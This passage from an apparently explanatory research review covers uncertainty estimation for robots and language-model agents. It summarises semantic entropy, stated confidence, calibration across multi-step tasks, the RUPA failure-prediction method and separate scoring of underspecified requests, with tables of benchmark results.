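In the researchers' tests, a simulated arm had to put a nut on a peg, and a real arm had to place a cup in one of two bins or insert a table leg into one of two holes. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 attempts. "Uncalibrated choice" uses an earlier steering method that picks the most likely option and never asks.

| Task and instruction | Policy alone | Uncalibrated choice | UPS with questions | UPS after training on corrections |
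|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Table leg, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Table leg, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Nut (simulated), clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut (simulated), ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

Questions helped mainly when the instruction was ambiguous, with gains of 15 points on the two real tasks and 30 points in simulation. With clear instructions, the differences were only 5 points, or one attempt in 20. The last column shows results with a small added network that learned from human corrections how to adjust the policy's actions.

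UPS also needed less human control than a method that requests help when an ensemble of policies disagrees. On average, people controlled the robot for 6% of a rollout with UPS and 16% with ensemble disagreement in the cup task, and for 5% and 26% in the table-leg task. When a person watched the robot and decided when to step in, the averages were 10% in the cup task and 6% in the table-leg task. These percentages count each question as a single step of human effort, which assumes that answering is much easier than steering an arm.

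The comparison supports responding differently to unclear instructions and missing skills, but this division does not match the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If it is unclear which bin a user means, training on any number of demonstrations of putting cups in bins would not remove the uncertainty, but one answer from the user would.

The 85% guarantee applies to the set of options, not to the robot's task success rate. The final success rate, averaged over clear and ambiguous instructions, was 85% for the cup, 72.5% for the table leg and 67.5% for the nut. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the difficulty of predicting precise physical contact. Their proof assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do, so an error in the world model can make a failing action look correct.

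A finding of "none of the above" can also result from bad luck. If the policy generates a suitable sequence 10% of the time, the chance that ten independent samples contain none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Drawing more samples would then take less effort than asking a person to take over.

Causes are harder to separate when one error affects several parts of the system. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out that a robot that misidentifies an object can carry the mistake into its understanding of the task, the input to its skill and its record of the scene. If it mistakes a bowl for a cup, all three may agree, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

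## Agents built on language models

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a message to the user or a command to a tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a cup from an online shop. The model may not have learned which search terms work, the user may not have mentioned a colour, and the shop's stock page may be out of date. The first search also determines which products the agent sees next, so one mistake can lead to others.

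### Semantic entropy

Entropy computed over wordings can be misleading because different wordings can have the same meaning. If a model is equally likely to answer a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", the entropy over these wordings is 1.10 nats, even though the model always gives the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings instead. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) computes it in three steps.

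1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and take their entropy.

Suppose ten answers are equally likely, and eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon. The semantic entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats, regardless of how many different wordings the answers use.

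Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model answers, so it misses errors that the model repeats. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the correct answer was *The Kentuckian*. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current uncertainty scores for language models have this limitation.

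Grouping equivalent actions is harder than grouping equivalent answers. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences. For example, the same email has different effects if it goes to different people, and two different searches may lead to the same product page. Sampling whole runs of an agent also takes a lot of compute.

### Stated confidence

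Stated confidence is a number that a model writes when asked how likely it is to be right. It requires neither token probabilities, which a provider may not expose, nor repeated sampling. The question can also cover the whole task, whereas token probabilities describe only the next piece of text. However, the number reflects what the model has learned to write about its own reliability, which may not match how often it succeeds.

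Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, found that stated confidence was much more useful in a large model than in smaller ones. They discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how quickly accuracy improved among the rest, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is ideal. For questions with one correct answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 with GPT-4.1, but only about 0.43 with two models of 8 and 12 billion parameters.

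### Questions with several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why entropy works well as a measure of epistemic uncertainty on unambiguous questions. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers, p\*, and the model's distribution, p. If only one answer is right, this divergence is −ln p(right answer). When entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the divergence must be large. When entropy is low, the divergence is usually small, because a model with a low average loss is seldom confident and wrong.

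The link between entropy and divergence from the truth disappears when several answers can be right. A model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Its divergence from the truth is zero if both answers really are equally common, but 0.693 nats if only one is right. Any score computed from the model's distribution alone has the same problem, because the truth might match that distribution exactly or put all the probability on the answer with the lowest probability under the model. With K possible answers, that lowest probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence in the second case is at least ln K.

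Ensembles do not solve the problem, because mutual information can be at its maximum even when the ensemble's average prediction is perfect. This happens when each member confidently gives a different answer and all these answers are right and equally common.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions, with 468 and 2,553 examples. They estimated the true answer distributions by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For a question about an essential component of the fire triangle, the counts gave probabilities of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by the model's divergence from the truth, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models, except that each ensemble combined three of them.

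| Score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA\*) | Several right answers (AmbigQA\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on internal features | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

For the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked the models' errors in the wrong order.

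These results measure how closely a model matches a distribution, not whether its answer is acceptable. A model that answers "heat" 99% of the time is always right about the fire triangle, but its answers diverge greatly from the Wikipedia frequencies. An agent that needs only one valid answer may therefore do better than the near-chance figures suggest.

Goloburda and colleagues tested this more practical case by accepting any valid answer. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with essential details removed. For the third version, they counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. The table shows scores averaged over five models, on the same scale from 0 (random) to 1 (ideal).

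| Score | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and underspecified questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores in the study became less accurate under ambiguity, but they remained better than random.

The two kinds of ambiguity caused opposite errors. When a question has several valid answers, the probability is divided among them, so even a correct answer seems uncertain. With ten equally likely answers, each has a negative log-probability of 2.3 nats. When a question lacked essential details, the models often answered consistently under one interpretation, so uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A request for "any cup" may therefore trigger a needless warning, while a user who forgets to specify a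 colour may get the wrong cup without warning.

### From steps to whole tasks

An agent can be well calibrated at every step and still give no reliable estimate of whether it will finish the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The agent states 90% confidence at each step, and each step is correct in 90% of runs, so the agent is perfectly calibrated about its steps. If errors are independent, all ten steps succeed in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of runs. If all the errors fall in the same 10% of runs, the task succeeds 90% of the time. If every run contains exactly one error, with each step failing equally often, the task never succeeds.

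For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when their outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 85.5% of the time when ρ = 0.5. For longer tasks, the exact success rate is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. If errors always coincide, that chance is 90% for the first step and 100% for every later step, so the whole task succeeds 90% of the time.

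Real agents can also repair mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search, so even the exact product of the step probabilities gives only the chance of a run without errors. Engineers could instead count a step as correct whenever the task can still succeed afterwards. The product would then equal the chance of success by definition, but to judge a step, they would need to know whether any way to complete the task remained.

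Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between errors in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They used an expert planner to calculate how many steps remained and counted a step as wrong if it increased that number. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of runs had no errors in the first 20 steps. Independent errors would have given 49%, the product of the success rates at each step, so errors tended to occur in the same runs. With stricter definitions of a correct step, repeated runs of the same game also showed errors concentrated in some runs more than others, so differences in difficulty between games do not fully explain the result.

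In the same experiment, when a run contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of them succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used to undo the damage.

When to interrupt an agent also depends on how easily a mistake could be reversed, as well as on the forecast risk of failure. A monitor may need to stop an agent before it sends an email, which is hard to reverse, at a risk level that would be acceptable before it opens a file. Lin and colleagues therefore define the benefit of an intervention as the expected result with it minus the expected result if the agent continues.

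### Stated confidence compared with a step count

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from several documents, with a limit of six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The baseline was a simple model that predicted success from the number of steps taken so far.

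Stated confidence did not consistently do better than the step count baseline. With Qwen2.5-32B, its AUROC was 0.591 against 0.562 for the step count, a difference that could be due to chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step count was uninformative (0.495) and stated confidence did better. In ALFWorld, the step count did much better, with 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was on average more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The step count was useful in ALFWorld because failing agents, like failing robots, often continued until the step limit.

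Calibration also changed as runs progressed. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four agents became more overconfident, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 readings. Runs still going near the limit have often gone wrong, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough.

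Combining all steps in one calibration figure can hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence at every step and succeeds in 80% of 300 early readings and 40% of 100 late ones. Its overall success rate is 70%, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the agent is overconfident by 30 points late in the run. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Qwen2.5-32B on all steps together, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but its late overconfidence hardly changed.

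*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives an even clearer example of run length being mistaken for confidence. A score based on the product of GPT-5.1's stated confidences predicted the outcome of ALFWorld runs with an AUROC of 0.909. When random numbers replaced the confidences, the AUROC was 0.916, and run length alone reached 0.957. The effect was weaker in a shopping simulation and small on a set of simulated websites.

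### Repetition and links between steps

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao et al., 2026) looks for signs of failure in how an agent's steps relate to one another. It first tests two common scores on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using Qwen3.5-27B. Stated confidence had an AUROC close to chance, at 0.485 for airline requests and 0.523 for retail requests. The probability of the generated text had AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301, well below chance, which means the agent's text tended to be more probable in runs that failed. This result may not be stable, because the same score for the same model reached 0.547 in the paper's main comparison on τ²-bench.

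Ma and colleagues then identified the most unusual step in each failed run. On a scale where 1 is highest, these steps averaged 0.98 for repetition of earlier actions and 0.88 for stagnation, or lack of progress. An agent that keeps sending the same failed search would show both signs. But they report these averages only for failed runs, so we can't tell from them how well either sign separates failures from successes.

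The RUPA method represents a run as a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. It connects each step to earlier steps it may depend on, for example because it repeats an action or responds to an error message. The starting risk score for each of the model's steps is its token entropy, while a tool result gets a higher score if it is empty, contradictory or an error. RUPA then adds a weighted average of the risk from connected earlier steps. The weight is larger when a step repeats an earlier action than when it simply follows the previous step, and smaller for older steps. The agent can therefore have a high risk score after a failed search even if its next message has low token entropy.

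The main comparison covered τ²-bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and general research questions from GAIA. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Token entropy | Text probability | Best competing agent method | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
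| Gemma4-26B | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.861 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but its lead over the best competing method was only 0.01 to 0.05. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with the AUROC of text probability ranging from 0.464 to 0.818. A team cannot assume that a score that works on one model will work on another.

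The connections in the graph seem to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as removing the graph (0.678). Repetition is more likely in long runs, so a comparison with a simple step count would help show how much of the remaining signal comes from length. Ma and colleagues partly address this by comparing methods after the same number of steps, and RUPA also did better in that comparison.

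The score can also guide the agent, which generates several possible actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest risk. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 21.3% of tasks this way, compared with 14.1% when token entropy guided the choice and 10.5% when it chose at random.

Changes in a model's uncertainty can help predict failure even before the first tool call. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used changes in uncertainty as a model wrote out its reasoning to train a classifier that predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Uncertainty fell more steeply when the answer was correct. On school mathematics problems, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across five small models, and in the best case the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. On logic puzzles, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

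### Requests that leave something out

An agent may be uncertain because it cannot find the right cup or because the user never said which cup they wanted. A single confidence score does not distinguish these cases, although the agent should ask the user only in the second. Matsnev's method asks the model for two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified and 1 if essential details are missing. Action confidence is the estimated chance that the next action will help complete the task. The model writes the request uncertainty before choosing an action and must ask for clarification if that number is 0.5 or higher.

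Matsnev tested five models on shopping tasks from WebShop and household tasks from ALFWorld. Half of the requests lacked details, such as a product's colour or the object to move. All the methods let the agent ask for clarification, and if it asked about an incomplete request, it received the full request and continued. Two comparison methods used a single confidence score, and one of them also kept earlier scores in the agent's history.

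The main measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that the agent noticed. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from Matsnev's results.

| Method | WebShop F1 | WebShop accuracy | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One confidence score, kept in history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
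| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Keeping the two numbers separate clearly worked better than combining them into a single score. In ALFWorld, it also identified incomplete requests more accurately than always asking for clarification, which has a similar F1 but only 50% accuracy. In WebShop, its average accuracy was no better than chance. Results varied widely between models, from 72% for GLM-4.7 to 21% for GPT-OSS-120B.

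Accuracy below 50% means that an agent tended to ask about the wrong requests. Some agents may have asked about detailed requests because these are harder to match with a product. The experiment labelled only whether a request was incomplete, not whether the agent could fulfil it, so it does not fully test whether the two numbers distinguish incomplete requests from an agent's lack of ability.

The extra instructions may also lower the success rate. Success rates across all tests averaged 28.6% when the agent gave one confidence score, 27.8% when it kept that score in its history, and 27.0% when it estimated request uncertainty separately. Matsnev suggests that estimating uncertainty uses reasoning the model would otherwise apply to the task. This explanation needs further testing, because the differences are small and each model attempted each set of tasks only once with each method.

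### Whether two categories are enough

According to Matsnev, Kirchhof and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple for agents. Their example is a chatbot that receives an underspecified request and must decide whether to ask a follow-up question. The uncertainty about what the user wants is aleatoric if the chatbot has to answer now, but epistemic if it can ask. They propose treating underspecification as a category of its own. Goloburda and colleagues similarly separate missing knowledge, several valid answers and unclear questions, because each calls for a different response.

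Taparia and colleagues tried to measure three sources of uncertainty separately. They reworded the question to measure input ambiguity, compared five fine-tuned versions of the model to measure gaps in knowledge, and sampled answers repeatedly to measure randomness in generation. In each case, they computed the semantic entropy of the answers. The table shows the AUROC for predicting wrong answers.

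| Questions and model | Rewording | Different model versions | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School mathematics, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The best score depended on the model and the task, which is a reason to measure several. But the experiment is weak evidence for three distinct kinds of uncertainty. Rewording a clear question can change an answer that the model has barely learned, so the first score may also reflect missing knowledge. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources of uncertainty overlap and that the scores do not add up to a total.

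One could reply that the additional categories are special cases of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Lin and colleagues partly agree. They classify an underspecified request as aleatoric, and an unreliable tool as aleatoric from the agent's current point of view. But they list tools, accumulated errors and communication between agents as further sources of uncertainty, while accepting that these can overlap with the original two. They also note that an agent can sometimes reduce uncertainty about a tool's result by repeating the query, which makes the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty less clear.

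The entropy split can handle these cases if the unknown quantity is something other than the model's weights. Suppose the user wants either a green or a black cup, and each colour comes in two sizes, only one of which is in stock. If all four combinations are equally likely to be the right order, the uncertainty is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Asking the user about the colour removes 0.69 nats, and checking the stock removes the other 0.69. All of this uncertainty is epistemic if the unknown quantity is the user's wishes and the shop's stock, but aleatoric if it is the model's weights.

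The reply is therefore right that agents do not need a new formula. But an agent cannot decide from the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" alone whether to ask the user or check the stock, because either analysis gives both parts of the uncertainty the same label.
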